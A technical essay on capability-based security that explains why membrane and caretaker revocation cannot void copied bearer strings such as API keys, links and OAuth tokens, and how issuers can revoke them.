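# Authority That Membrane Revocation Cannot Take Back

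## What a membrane is and what it lets through

In computer security, a membrane is a layer of wrappers around a group of software objects. A program can lend its objects to another program through the membrane and later revoke all of that access in one step, including access to objects the borrower found only by following links from the ones it started with. Membranes are useful for running code that isn't fully trusted, such as a plug-in or an advertising script on a web page. The same need arises when a company gives an AI agent access to its project files for only a morning.

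An owner who lends access may later trust the borrower less and want it back. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) gives everyday examples: an employee leaves the company, or a renter is late with a payment. A membrane meets one version of this need, because switching it off disables every object reference that crossed it. It does not revoke text, though, and a good deal of access now takes the form of text. A borrower that copied a download link or a password before the membrane was switched off still has it afterward. Membranes let text through on purpose, for a reason that is sound on its own terms and depends on how capabilities work.

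### Capabilities

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro contrast two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names as text. To open those files, it needs the power to open any file the user might have named, so it runs with the user's whole power over the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes the open connections to `cat`. `cat` needs no other power to do the job, although on today's systems it still has much more.

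An open connection like that is close to a capability: a reference that both names an object and gives its holder the power to use it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on building secure systems out of capabilities, lists the only ways a program can get one. The program may have had it from the start, it may have created the object, or its own creator may have built the reference in. Otherwise, another program that already holds references to both the program and the object must pass it the reference. A program cannot get a capability by guessing or by learning the object's name.

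Real languages need help to meet this ideal. Van Cutsem's lecture *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* lists the conditions under which sharing references amounts to sharing power. JavaScript already makes references unforgeable and lets an object hide its private variables. The application must also ensure that modules can't communicate through global variables or tamper with exported objects, and that no powerful objects are within reach by default. In his example, two modules share a log. Wrapping the log would not stop one of them, called Bob, from importing the file-system library, which is open to any module in an ordinary JavaScript server program, and reading the application's stored credentials from disk.

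### Permission and authority

Papers on capabilities give programs human names. Alice usually owns a resource called Carol, which Bob wants to use. Miller uses Alice and Bob to distinguish permission from authority, which people often confuse. In the example, Alice may write to the Unix password file. Bob may not, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he sends into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file through Alice, even though he lacks permission to write to it directly.

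A program's permission is what it may do directly to the objects it can reach, while its authority includes every effect it can cause, even through other programs. Miller counts only open means of influence, not hidden signals such as timing. Whether a borrower can still do damage depends on its authority.

Permission is easy to look up. Unfortunately, nobody can compute authority exactly in general, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. Miller overestimates it instead, which is safe. The crudest estimate assumes that every program passes on everything it can, so an analyst needs only the map of references and doesn't have to read any code. But under this estimate, many harmless arrangements look unsafe. A tighter estimate comes from reading the code of a few programs, relying on what they actually do, and assuming the worst about all the others. A caretaker, the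 simplest device for revoking a capability, looks useless under the crude estimate, because it is a forwarder that holds a reference to Carol and could hand that reference to Bob. An analyst has to read its code to rule that out.

### The caretaker

In a plain capability system, Alice shares access to Carol by sending Bob a copy of her own reference. Redell points out that by the time Alice changes her mind, Bob may have made more copies and passed some of them on. Sending him a weaker reference as a replacement doesn't help, since Alice has to assume he kept the first one. Redell concludes that "privileges once granted can never be revoked".

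He considers some ways around this that still let Bob hold the copies, but each has a problem. Alice could search Bob's memory and erase every copy, provided she controls Bob. But if Bob keeps running during the search, the copies can move, and some may already have reached programs that Alice does not control. Alternatively, the owner of an object could change its internal identifier, which invalidates every existing reference at once, but this cuts off everyone else who was using the object along with Bob.

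It is better never to give Bob the real reference. Instead, Alice puts a small program between Bob and Carol that passes on his requests for as long as she allows it. Redell calls this program a caretaker and describes it as a standard "escape hatch" in protection systems. He had reservations about it because each access requires an extra call and, in the systems of his day, Bob would notice that he was calling a program instead of, say, reading a block of memory. He went on to design a more efficient form of indirection inside the operating system, which lets each program that passes on a capability keep the power to withdraw it from programs further down the chain.

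Miller restates the caretaker in a few lines of E, a programming language built around capabilities. A function takes Carol as input, sets a variable `enabled` to true, and creates two objects that share the variable, a forwarder and a gate. The forwarder accepts any message. If `enabled` is true, it sends the message to Carol and returns her answer; if not, it raises an error. The gate has one command that sets `enabled` to true and another that sets it to false. Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the gate. In Miller and Shapiro's version, the owner's control erases the forwarder's reference to Carol, so revocation is permanent. With Miller's gate, Alice can restore Bob's access after revoking it.

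When Alice turns the gate off, Bob loses the authority to use Carol, but no permission changes. He only ever had permission to use the forwarder, and he still has it. Decades after Redell had shown how capability systems can support revocation, some researchers still claimed it was impossible. Miller thinks this is because they looked only at permissions. Looking only at permissions can also mislead an auditor. Karger and Herbert once proposed giving a security officer a list of every program with permission to use a compromised object. Miller points out that Bob would not be on that list even while his access was live, because Alice had followed good practice and given him a forwarder rather than direct access to Carol.

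Alice also has to be able to reach the switch, which is easy on a single machine. If Alice, Bob and Carol are on three machines, Alice can run the caretaker on her own machine, but then all of Bob's traffic to Carol has to pass through it. If she puts the caretaker on Carol's machine instead, a network fault may block her order to disable it while Bob continues to use it. Miller's remedy is a dead man's switch, which turns off Bob's access if Carol's machine loses contact with Alice's for longer than a set timeout. Alice can decide whether to restore access when the network recovers. The timeout limits how long Bob can keep access that Alice meant to end.

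A more serious weakness is that the caretaker passes Carol's answers along unchanged. Suppose Carol is a project object whose method for setting the title returns the project itself, a common practice in object-oriented code that lets programmers chain calls. When Bob sets the title through the forwarder, he gets back a direct reference to the project. He can then bypass the forwarder, so Alice can't cut off his access by switching it off. Miller says the caretaker protects Alice only if she can rely on Carol not to give clients direct access to herself.

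Something like this can happen even if Carol is neither malicious nor badly written, because most useful objects have parts. If Bob asks the project for its folder, he receives a direct reference to the folder, which he can still use after the project's caretaker is turned off. Alice could write a special caretaker for each method that returns something, but she would have to find every such method and keep checking for new ones as the software changes.

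### The membrane

A membrane does this automatically. Whenever a capability passes through in either direction, the membrane puts a forwarder around it, and all the forwarders share one switch. In outline, Miller's code works like this:

```
make_membrane(target):
    switch = on

    wrap(thing):
        if thing is data:
            return thing
        return a forwarder that, for each call it receives:
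            stops with an error if switch is off
            wraps every argument
            makes the call on thing
            wraps the result and returns it

    return wrap(target), plus a gate that turns switch on or off
```

When Bob requests the folder while the switch is on, the forwarder makes the call on the real project, which returns the real folder. `wrap` then puts a new forwarder around the folder before Bob receives it. The wrapped folder works like any other, and if Bob gets a file object from it, that file is wrapped too. The chained call that bypassed the caretaker is also harmless here, because the project it returns to Bob is wrapped.

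The membrane also has to wrap the arguments that travel from Bob to Carol, whom Alice is protecting, because Bob could otherwise use them to regain direct access to the project. Suppose he gives the project a listener, an object of his own, and asks the project to call it whenever something changes. With only a caretaker in between, the project receives a direct reference to the listener. When a change occurs, the project might call the listener and pass itself as the thing that changed, which would give Bob a direct reference again. Under a membrane, the project receives a wrapped listener. If the project passes itself to that wrapper, the wrapper wraps the argument on its way to Bob. The membrane therefore keeps the two apart even when both are trying to stay connected, and Alice no longer has to rely on Carol's good behaviour. Miller adds that this short version is secure but too inefficient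 for practical use.

Van Cutsem treats this spreading as the feature that separates a membrane from an ordinary wrapper. If a membrane surrounds a web page's `window` object, reading `window.document` through it returns a wrapped document. Working libraries behave the same way. Hackage's documentation for *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke*, a Haskell module for revoking objects shared over a network, describes a function that takes a capability and returns a wrapped copy and a revoke action. After the action runs, calls across the membrane in either direction return errors, and this applies to every object the borrower reached through the first one.

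### The exemption for data

The first test inside `wrap` makes an exception for data, such as numbers and text. The function returns data without a forwarder, so the switch has no effect on it. Bob can ask a wrapped settings object for a password. When Alice turns off the switch, the wrapped object stops working, but Bob still has the password in memory as ordinary text.

In a comment at this point in the code, Miller writes that data provides "only irrevocable knowledge", so there is no reason to wrap it. The comment combines two claims that deserve different amounts of confidence.

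A membrane cannot revoke knowledge. Bob has to read a value to use it, and once he has read it, he can make his own copy. Even if the membrane wrapped a string and let Bob ask for its characters one by one, he could write them down in order and still have the string after the wrapper was revoked.

The other claim, expressed by the word "only", is that Bob gets nothing except knowledge. Miller argues that access to data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out which integer it needs can have that integer. No owner grants permission to use an integer, so no owner can withdraw that permission. Miller applies the same reasoning to a private key, which is a large integer, and he is right to do so within his model, where data provides information and never access.

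But that assumes that knowing a string gives no access to anything. The assumption holds inside a single capability system. Bob may know that Alice's code refers to an object as `carol`, but he can't use the name to reach the object, because nothing in the system turns the text into a reference. Redell similarly observed that sending the bits of a capability's internal form is not the same as sending the capability.

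Outside such a system, the assumption can fail badly. A private key is just an integer until a server accepts it as proof of who is calling, which makes it a bearer string, meaning text that gives access to whoever presents it. Miller knew about this boundary, so it would be unfair to call the exemption a bug in his code. Later in the thesis, he writes that machines on the Internet can exchange only bits, and that nothing can stop a channel for bits between machines that distrust each other from carrying permissions.

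 The code is correct for the setting he describes, and trouble comes from using it in a different one.

JavaScript membranes typically follow Miller's exemption and pass primitive values, including strings and numbers, through unwrapped. Web applications use many strings that grant access to something, so when a programmer puts part of one behind a membrane, those strings can cross it unwrapped.

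### Bob's morning

An example with invented times and figures shows how much can get past a membrane that works perfectly. Alice runs a customer project and wants a report on it from Bob, a report-writing program. At 09:00 she gives Bob the project object through a membrane, and at 12:00 she turns the switch off. By then Bob has collected six things.

| What Bob has at 12:00 | Details | How the membrane treated it |
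|---|---|---|
| A folder object | Bob got it from the project object | Wrapped it |
| A download link | Made at 10:00, valid for seven days | Passed it as text |
| An API key | No expiry date | Passed it as text |
| Session tokens | A 15-minute access token, renewed at 11:50, and a 30-day refresh token, issued at 09:00 | Passed them as text |
| A customer list | The full text | Passed it as text |
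| A webhook | Registered over a network connection that Alice never wrapped | Never came into contact with it |

An API key is a string that a program sends to an online service with each request to show that it may use the service. An access token is similar but works only for a short time, and a refresh token lets its holder get new access tokens without logging in again. A webhook is a standing instruction to a service to send a message to a given address whenever a particular event occurs.

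Bob may have meant no harm. A report writer might make a download link so that readers can fetch the figures, and register a webhook so that the report updates when the project changes. Only the webhook did not depend on the exemption for data, because Bob could open network connections without asking Alice, much as the module in Van Cutsem's lecture could import the file system.

At 12:00 the project object stops working for Bob, but the folder object is the only one of the six things in the table that stops too. The access token expires at 12:05, but Bob can use the refresh token to get another. The link will work for nearly another week, and the API key will work until somebody cancels it. Bob can still reread the customer list, and the next change to the project will still send a message to the address he registered. At 12:01 Alice could test every reference she lent through the membrane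 and find that none of them work, even though Bob still has this other access.

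## Why a copied string keeps its power

At 12:01 Bob's folder object no longer works but his API key does, although he got both through the same membrane. The folder object stopped working because Bob could reach the folder only through a wrapper, which revocation disabled. The explanation for the key starts with a 1980s dispute about whether a capability system can stop a program from giving its access away.

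### Boebert's argument

W. E. Boebert argued in a 1984 paper that an ordinary capability machine could not enforce a standard rule of military secrecy. Researchers cited the paper for years as a reason to distrust capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) went through the argument step by step.

The rules give each program a clearance and each store of data a classification. A program may read only data at or below its own level. It may write only to places at or above its own level, a rule called the "star property". Without this rule, a program with high clearance could copy a secret into a file with a low classification, where any program could read it.

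Boebert's example has two programs and two segments of memory, Low and High. Alice, who is not the owner this time, has low clearance, and Bob has high clearance. A trusted component hands out capabilities according to the rules, which gives this starting position:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (low clearance) | read and write | write |
| Bob (high clearance) | read | read and write |

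The attack takes four steps.

1. Alice takes her capability to write to Low and writes a copy of it into the Low segment itself.
2. Bob reads the Low segment, as he may, and now holds that capability too.
3. Bob reads a secret from High.
4. Bob uses his new capability to write the secret to Low, where Alice can read it.

At every step the program uses a capability it holds, and nobody forges anything. The leak is possible because Alice can put a capability in the same place as ordinary data.

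### Keeping capabilities apart from data

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works on the machine Boebert described. They object that he assumed a program can send a capability wherever it can send data, which most capability systems don't allow. In those systems, the operating system's kernel or the language's runtime treats reading a capability and reading data as separate operations with separate permissions. The trusted component can then let Alice write data to High and let Bob read data from Low, while refusing every permission that would let a capability pass from one level to the other. Alice can still fill the Low segment with any text, but her capability can't reach Bob that way. The paper also cites a formal proof from 2000 that a system that controls the two kinds of transfer separately can enforce the star property.

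KeyKOS, an operating system that had run commercial applications since 1983, kept data and capabilities apart by storing them in different places. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) explains that a page holds 4,096 bytes of code or data, a node has 16 slots for capabilities, and neither can hold what the other does. Programs never handle capabilities directly. A program asks the kernel to use the one in, say, slot 5, and a message to another program has separate places for a string of bytes and for up to four capabilities. If Alice writes "slot 5" on a shared page, Bob learns only a number, and when he uses it, the kernel looks in his own slot 5.

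This design protects capabilities even if an attacker reads their bits. In March 2026, Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, asked a mailing list of capability researchers for the pros and cons of different designs. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, brought up Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let a program read memory it has no right to read. He wrote that an attacker could use them to extract the bits of a KeyKOS capability, but no operation turns those bits back into something the kernel will accept. A secret number in ordinary memory has no such protection, because the number is all an attacker needs. Shapiro thinks the flaws may have put an end to designs that rely on such numbers without help from hardware.

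Karp wondered whether an attacker might read the bits and then use Rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits in memory, to write them somewhere the kernel would treat them as a capability. Shapiro replied that in Coyotos, a later system in the same line, bits count as a capability because they are in slots that only the kernel can address. He therefore believes the attack would already have to be running inside the kernel. He was more cautious about a possible future version that would mix capabilities and data on the same page, with special hardware to mark which is which.

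Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's result holds in any system that can't distinguish a transfer of data from a transfer of a capability. This concession covers much of what Bob took from Alice. Their example is Amoeba, a distributed operating system in which a capability is a string of bits, though they add that the designers of some other systems of this type found ways to avoid the problem. They also quote a 1989 paper by Li Gong, who wrote that "a capability is just a bit string", and they treat this as a misunderstanding. Gong's statement was wrong about systems like KeyKOS, but it's a fair description of an API key.

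Suppose somebody tries Boebert's attack on a system that does keep capabilities and data apart. Low is now a wiki page, and the wiki's server accepts edits from anyone who presents the right API key. Alice writes the key on the page, which the system allows because the key is text and she may write text there. Bob may read the page, so he gets the key, and if he has a network route to the server he can now post secrets to the wiki. The system still bans moving capabilities between levels, but the ban never applied to the key, which the system handled as 32 characters of data. A membrane lets the key through for the same reason.

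Bob can use the key directly only if he can reach a service that accepts it, so cutting off his network access would stop him, even though he would still have the key.

### Keys and references

Miller and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the metaphor teachers often use to explain capabilities, that of keys that open locked doors. Someone with a key has to choose a door to try it on and may not know what it opens, whereas an object reference already identifies the object it gives access to.

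For revocation, though, the important difference is how access spreads. Miller and colleagues say a system has "access-controlled delegation channels" if program X can pass access to program Y only when X already has access to Y. Object references meet this test, because Alice can't send Bob a reference to Carol unless she already holds a reference to Bob. So no transfer can connect two objects that had no path between them. If Alice wants to be sure that Ted, a friend of Bob's, will never get a reference to Carol, she can check that no path in the map of references leads to Ted from anything with access to Carol.

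Keys fail the test because the metaphor lets people give copies to anyone. Bearer strings fail it too, because Bob can put an API key in an email, a log file or a screenshot, and Ted can use it without ever having had a connection to Bob inside Alice's system. Alice's map of references doesn't show any of these routes, so she can't use it to list the programs that might have a copy.

Open files in Unix fall between the two. A program refers to an open file by a small number, such as 3, but passing that number to another program doesn't give it access to the file. To share the open file, the program has to send it through a socket, a connection between running programs. Unix controls access to that socket with an access list rather than with capabilities, so Miller and colleagues consider open files close, but not quite equivalent, to object references.

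### When a reference becomes text

Even systems built on references sometimes need strings. E, the language in which Miller wrote his caretaker, can run objects on several machines, but two machines that have never been in contact have no reference to send a message over. E therefore lets a reference be turned into a text address that starts with `captp://`. Miller calls this address an offline capability and mentions encrypted email as one way to send it. Anyone who has the text can use it to get a working reference to the object from E.

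The address contains an identifier for the machine process that hosts the object, which lets the caller check that it has reached the right process. It also contains a large secret number, which E's designers call a Swiss number, to show the host that the caller is entitled to that object. According to Miller, these strings are as safe as ordinary references as long as people send them securely, which E leaves to the sender. He doesn't claim that E can track a string after someone has sent it.

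The strings exist because E's live references don't last. If a network failure separates two machines, the references between them break permanently. After a crash, E can restore a process from its last saved state, but its references to objects in other processes come back broken, and only an offline capability can reconnect them. The string therefore has to keep working after the connection is lost.

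That durability makes memory harder to free. While programs hold only references to an object, its host can detect when the last reference is gone and free the memory. Once someone has made a string for the object, the host can no longer determine whether anybody might still want it, because a copy could be on paper or in an inbox. The host therefore keeps a record linking the secret number to the object, and the object stays in memory as long as the record exists.

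A string like this can get Bob past a membrane, depending on which object it leads to. If Alice's project has a method that returns its own `captp://` address, the membrane passes the address to Bob as text. Because the address leads to the real project, he can still use it after the switch is off, as long as he can connect to the host. If he instead makes an address for the wrapped project he already holds, it leads only to the wrapper. He can still connect to it after 12:00, but every call will return an error.

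### What a random token prevents

A secret number keeps strangers out because they can't guess it. Suppose a service issues tokens of 128 random bits and an attacker can try a billion a second, far more than a real service would allow. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tokens, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. On average, the attacker would have to try half of them to find a particular token, which would take about 5.4 × 10²¹ years, or roughly 390 billion times the age of the universe.

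If the service had a million valid tokens and any one of them would do, the attacker's expected wait would drop to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ years, still some 780,000 times the age of the universe. The calculation assumes that the service picks its tokens with a good random number generator. If it used something predictable, such as the time of day, the attacker would have far fewer candidates to try.

None of this makes the token harder to copy. In hexadecimal it is 32 characters long, and Bob can paste it into a message in a second. Doubling its length to 256 bits would make it much harder to guess, but he could paste the 64 characters just as easily. When a vendor calls a secret link secure because nobody could guess it, the claim is probably true, but it doesn't cover people who have already seen the link.

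So Bob's strings and his references share one safeguard, which is that an outsider can't forge either. Miller presents the Swiss number as protection against forging, and it works well for that, but making the number longer doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

### Copying and relaying

A program can share its access without handing over the reference that provides it. Bob can act for Ted much as Alice acted for Bob in Miller's password-file example. Ted names a file, and Bob fetches it through his wrapped folder and sends Ted the contents. Ted can read everything in the folder that Bob can, even though he never holds a reference to it.

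Alice can't do much about this while Bob's access lasts. Checking that no reference can pass from Bob to Ted won't help, because Bob can use his access on Ted's behalf as long as the two can exchange messages. For the same reason, making capabilities impossible to copy wouldn't stop Bob from acting for Ted. Rajunas and colleagues mention proposals for such capabilities and doubt that any of them limits the spread of access adequately while still letting programmers get their work done.

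Relaying does let Alice cut off Ted, however. Ted depends on Bob for every request, so when she turns off the switch at 12:00, both lose access. The same happens if Bob gives Ted his reference to the wrapped folder, because that reference points to the wrapper. Miller and colleagues make this point about the plain forwarder, which cuts off Ted and anyone else whose access passes through it when Alice disables it.

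But if Bob sends Ted the API key, Ted needs nothing more from him. Even if Alice turns off the switch, stops Bob's program and wipes the machine it ran on, Ted can still present the key to the service from another country a month later.

Copying also needs much less of a connection than relaying. A relay works only while Bob can receive requests and send back answers, but to copy a key he just needs to get 32 characters out once. Take Boebert's two-level system, and suppose it keeps capabilities apart from data. If Bob, who has high clearance, wants Alice to write secrets to Low for him, he has to send her the secrets first, which the star property forbids. If keys are data instead and Alice has left one on the page, Bob can write the secrets himself, so a single permitted message from low to high is enough to break the rule.

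Rajunas and colleagues recognised a milder form of the problem in KeyKOS. They made access revocable with something much like a caretaker, but warned that if two programs can exchange capabilities, the owner may not be able to sever the connection, because one program can pass the other a route around the object in the middle. They thought an extra layer that monitors the exchange gives enough control in some cases. A membrane is such a layer, but it relies on everything that needs wrapping being recognisable as a capability, and an API key is not recognisable as one.

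### Whether anyone can revoke a key

Miller and colleagues wrote their paper partly to refute the belief that capability-based access can't be revoked. They accept, however, that the belief is true if capabilities are like keys. In that metaphor, only people hold keys. A door can't hold a key and use it to open another door, so Alice can't build a caretaker. She could only ask people to return their copies.

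This account of the metaphor leaves out changing the lock, which an online service can do for one key at a time. The service might keep a table with a row for each key it has issued. Bob's row would show which project his key opens and whether the key is still valid. The service would look up the key before doing anything else with a request. If somebody marked Bob's row as cancelled, his key would stop working, and so would every copy, including the one he sent to Ted.

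The row does the same job as the caretaker's `enabled` variable. So a service can revoke a key if it keeps a record of each grant and checks it. Alice's membrane can't revoke the key, because the record belongs to the issuer and the switch has no connection to it. E's offline capabilities work the same way. According to Miller, the host's duty to honour a string can end on a date set in advance, when somebody cancels it, or when the host process crashes.

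Revoking only Bob's access requires a separate record for each grant. If Alice gave the same API key to Bob and to her accounting program, cancelling it would stop both. Redell found the same drawback in changing an object's internal identifier. Some strings make separate records impossible. In the discussion that Karp started, Rob Meijer gave the example of a file store that lets anyone read a file by supplying its hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the contents. Everyone with access to the file uses the same string, so the store cannot refuse it to Bob without refusing it to everyone.

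Looking up a record for every request need not take much computation. Karp described a token system he had helped design for the computer company HPE, which wanted each server to handle many thousands of requests a second. For each request, the server did one quick table lookup for every step in the chain of programs that had passed the access along. Karp considered this a good reason to prefer such tokens to certificates, which require the server to verify digital signatures.

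### Certificates and secret keys

Karp asked because he belongs to a group that is writing a specification for how AI agents pass permissions to one another across organisations, and he expected the group to choose zcaps, a type of certificate. A zcap is a signed statement that the owner of a certain cryptographic key may do a certain thing. To use it, a program must also prove that it has the secret half of the key, normally by signing its request, so someone who finds only the certificate in a log file can't use it.

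Pierre Thierry replied that an important drawback of capabilities made of bits is that "you lose the confinement property", so the owner can no longer limit where the access goes. Karp asked why certificates wouldn't lose it too, since he could share a zcap and its secret key with Thierry just as he could share a token.

Karp seems to be right about this. A secret key is also a string of bits, so a certificate just gives Bob two strings to send to Ted instead of one. The 2003 paper supports him. It uses SPKI, an earlier certificate system, as its real-world example of capabilities as keys, and notes that a holder may give a copy of an SPKI certificate to anyone.

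Certificates still protect better than bearer strings against accidental leaks. Systems write bearer strings into logs and error reports even when nobody means to share access, whereas a program that uses certificates signs its requests and doesn't need to send its secret key. In August 2026, *Bearer URIs RFC* (Thierry, 2026) proposed a standard form of web address with the token inside it. Karp replied that an AI agent safety task force he belonged to had ruled out bearer tokens because they leak, and he complained of systems that log things "they're explicitly told not to log". He did not claim that certificates would stop a holder who wanted to share access.

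How much a holder risks by sharing a secret key depends on what else the key is used for. If Bob uses one key for everything, giving it to Ted lets Ted do everything Bob can do and sign statements in his name, so Bob might well hesitate. But Karp said he prefers to create a new key pair for each certificate, to protect privacy. Bob can then share one certificate and its key without risking anything else, so he has about as little reason to refuse as he would with a bearer string.

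Thierry and Karp also disagreed about revocation. Thierry thought that people who choose certificates to avoid a central service can't have an up-to-date list of revoked certificates. Karp saw no difference from tokens, since in both cases the owner sends the resource a message to stop honouring the grant. That seems correct for a single server. But if fifty servers accept the certificate and each checks it without consulting the others, the message has to reach all fifty, and Ted can keep using any server it hasn't reached.

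Binding access to a secret key would be more effective if Bob couldn't copy the key, for instance if it were inside a chip that signs requests but never reveals it. Bob could still sign requests for Ted, but Ted would have to ask him each time, and would lose access when Bob did.

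## Voiding links, API keys and session tokens at the issuer

At 12:01 Bob still has a download link, an API key and two session tokens that Alice's membrane passed as text. To stop them from working, she has to go to the services that issued them. Whether and how soon that works depends on what the server checks when someone presents one.

### Looking up a string or checking its signature

Bob's session tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. They are bearer tokens, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that the holder of such a token doesn't have to prove possession of a secret key to use it. If Ted sends a request with Bob's token, the server can check only the token.

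*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two ways to check a token. In a lookup, the token is only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The server that holds Alice's project sends the token to the issuer, which finds the record and replies with what the token allows. In an offline check, the token itself contains the holder's rights and the expiry time, signed by the issuer. The project server verifies the signature, reads the expiry time and decides without contacting anyone.

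If the server looks up each credential, the issuer can end Bob's access by deleting the record or marking it void. If the server checks credentials offline, changing the issuer's records doesn't alter the text in Bob's memory, and the signature is still correct at 12:01. Karp thought that the only significant difference between a random token and an encrypted certificate its holder can't read is where the information that goes with it is stored. That difference matters a great deal for revocation, because Alice can get a record changed but can't edit Bob's copy of a certificate.

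A signed token can also be looked up at the issuer, so a token's format doesn't determine how it is checked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard for this lookup, in which the reply has one required field, `active`, that is either true or false. Before replying, the issuer must run every test that applies: whether the token has expired, whether its valid period has started, whether it has been revoked, whether its signature is valid, and whether it can be used at the server making the request.

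Suppose the project server checks whether each token has been revoked, while a search server with a copy of the same project checks only the token's signature and expiry time. Alice has the issuer revoke Bob's access token at 12:00. The project server refuses it immediately, but the search server keeps accepting it until it expires at 12:05. Someone who tried the token only on the project server would wrongly conclude that it had stopped working everywhere.

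Richer recommends that the reply for an inactive token contain only the value false, so that outsiders learn nothing about the issuer's internal state. A test at 12:06 would therefore produce the same reply whether Alice's revocation had worked or the token had expired.

### How long a voided string keeps working

A string works until it expires or until every server that checks it has received notice that it is void. Neither limit applies to a string that decrypts a file Bob has already downloaded, because no server checks it. Most servers check a string only when a request arrives, so a long download that began before the string stopped working may continue to the end.

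With lookups, the delay is usually short but not zero. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that an issuer invalidates a token immediately, but that in practice the change may reach some servers before others. They ask implementers to keep this delay small but give no figure, so an owner who needs one has to get it from the provider or measure it.

Caching, in which a server saves the issuer's answer and reuses it for a while, adds to the delay. A server that receives 500 requests a second with the same token sends the issuer 30,000 queries a minute if it looks up each one, but only one if it keeps each answer for 60 seconds. But if it saved the answer "active" at 11:59:59, Bob can use the token there until 12:00:59. Each server has its own cache, so during that minute some servers may refuse him while others let him in. Richer lets the designer decide how long a server keeps an answer, as long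 as it doesn't keep it past the expiry time stated in it. Richer also suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off and accept the extra traffic.

With offline checks, Alice has to wait for the token to expire. If the token has lifetime L and age a when she revokes it, Bob can use it for another L − a, which is at most L. The average is L/2 if she is equally likely to revoke it at any point in its life.

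| Token lifetime | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The averages are a bit low because they assume that Bob gets a new token only when the old one expires. Many programs renew early to avoid interruptions. If Bob renews at regular intervals of length r, his newest token is on average r/2 old, so the average wait is L − r/2. With a 24-hour token renewed every 16 hours, the average wait is 16 hours instead of 12. If Bob expects to lose access at noon, he can renew one second before and keep access for almost the full L, so Alice should plan for a wait of L.

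The issuer can shorten the wait by publishing a denial list of voided tokens, which each server checks along with the token's signature. If a server fetches the list every minute, Bob can use a voided token for about another minute instead of until it expires. The list can leave out tokens that have expired, so short lifetimes keep it small. A company that voids 1,000 tokens an hour would need up to 24,000 entries if its tokens last 24 hours, but no more than 250 if they last 15 minutes.

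A server that can't fetch the latest list faces the problem that Miller's dead man's switch addresses. It can refuse everyone until the connection returns, or it can keep using the old list and let Bob in. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues mentioned this kind of communication between issuer and server and noted that it had no standard yet.

An issuer can also set a cut-off time instead of listing tokens. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, does this for temporary sessions. A program on AWS can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive credentials that last for a limited time. To end those sessions early, an administrator attaches a rule to the role that refuses any session started before a given time. The rule covers every earlier session, including any that Alice never knew about, but it also stops every other program using the role until that program starts a new session.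 Bob can start a new session too, unless Alice has also removed his right to take on the role.

### The kinds of string compared

Services differ, but the table gives the usual arrangements.

| String | What the server checks | Who can void it | How long it lasts otherwise | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret link | A record of the link | The person who shared the item, or the service | Minutes for a password reset, often indefinitely for a shared document | Access for everyone with the same link |
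| Signed storage link | Signature and expiry time, sometimes also the signer's current rights | Whoever controls the signing key or the file | Until the time in the link | Often every link signed with that key |
| API key | A record of the key | The account's owner or an administrator | Often indefinitely | Every program that uses the key |
| Session cookie | A record of the session, or a signature | The user or the service, if a record exists | Hours to months | Anything else running in that session |
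| OAuth refresh token | A record or signature, at the issuer | The program that received it, the account's owner, or the issuer | The issuer's choice, possibly with no end | Usually access tokens from the same grant |
| OAuth access token, looked up | A record at the issuer | The same parties, if the issuer supports it | Usually minutes or hours | Possibly the refresh token |
| Self-contained signed token | Signature and expiry time | The issuer, if servers consult a denial list or cut-off time | Until the time in the token | Nothing for a single denial-list entry |

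The issuer of self-contained tokens can also retire the signing key. Once every server stops trusting that key, Bob's token fails, along with every other token signed with it.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth deployments usually limit the wait by issuing short-lived access tokens that the program can renew. *Security best practices for OAuth 2.0 and OIDC*, a guide from the security vendor Airlock, recommends that access tokens last less than an hour and that the lifetime of refresh tokens depend on the use case. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, describes short-lived tokens as ones that expire within minutes or hours.

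A program can use its refresh token only at the issuer, so the issuer can refuse each renewal. This limits how long Bob keeps access, even if the project server only checks signatures. Bob renewed at 11:50, so if the issuer voids the refresh token at 12:00, his last access token expires at 12:05. If Alice doesn't have the token voided until 12:10, Bob might have renewed a second earlier, which would give him access until almost 12:25.

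Voiding only the access token may achieve nothing, since Bob can use the refresh token to get another. The revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues allows the issuer to void the refresh token along with an access token but doesn't require it. When somebody revokes the refresh token, an issuer that can void access tokens should void all those from the same grant. The standard requires issuers to be able to void refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to void access tokens.

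Alice can't send the standard revocation request herself, because the issuer accepts it only from the program that received the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the request for a program that no longer needs access, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled it. They note that the account owner may also withdraw a grant by other means. In practice Alice would look for a list of connected applications in her account settings, or ask an administrator.

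If she asks Bob to revoke his own tokens and he reports that the issuer confirmed it, she shouldn't rely on his report much, because the issuer sends the same success code, 200, whether it has revoked a token or doesn't recognise the string. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that a program couldn't do anything useful with an error, and that an invalid token is already in the state the program wanted. That is sensible for a program tidying up after itself, but if Bob's clean-up code drops the last character of the token, it gets a 200 for a string that never existed, and the real token still works. A 503 reply, which means the service is unavailable, is at least clear, because the program must then assume the token still exists.

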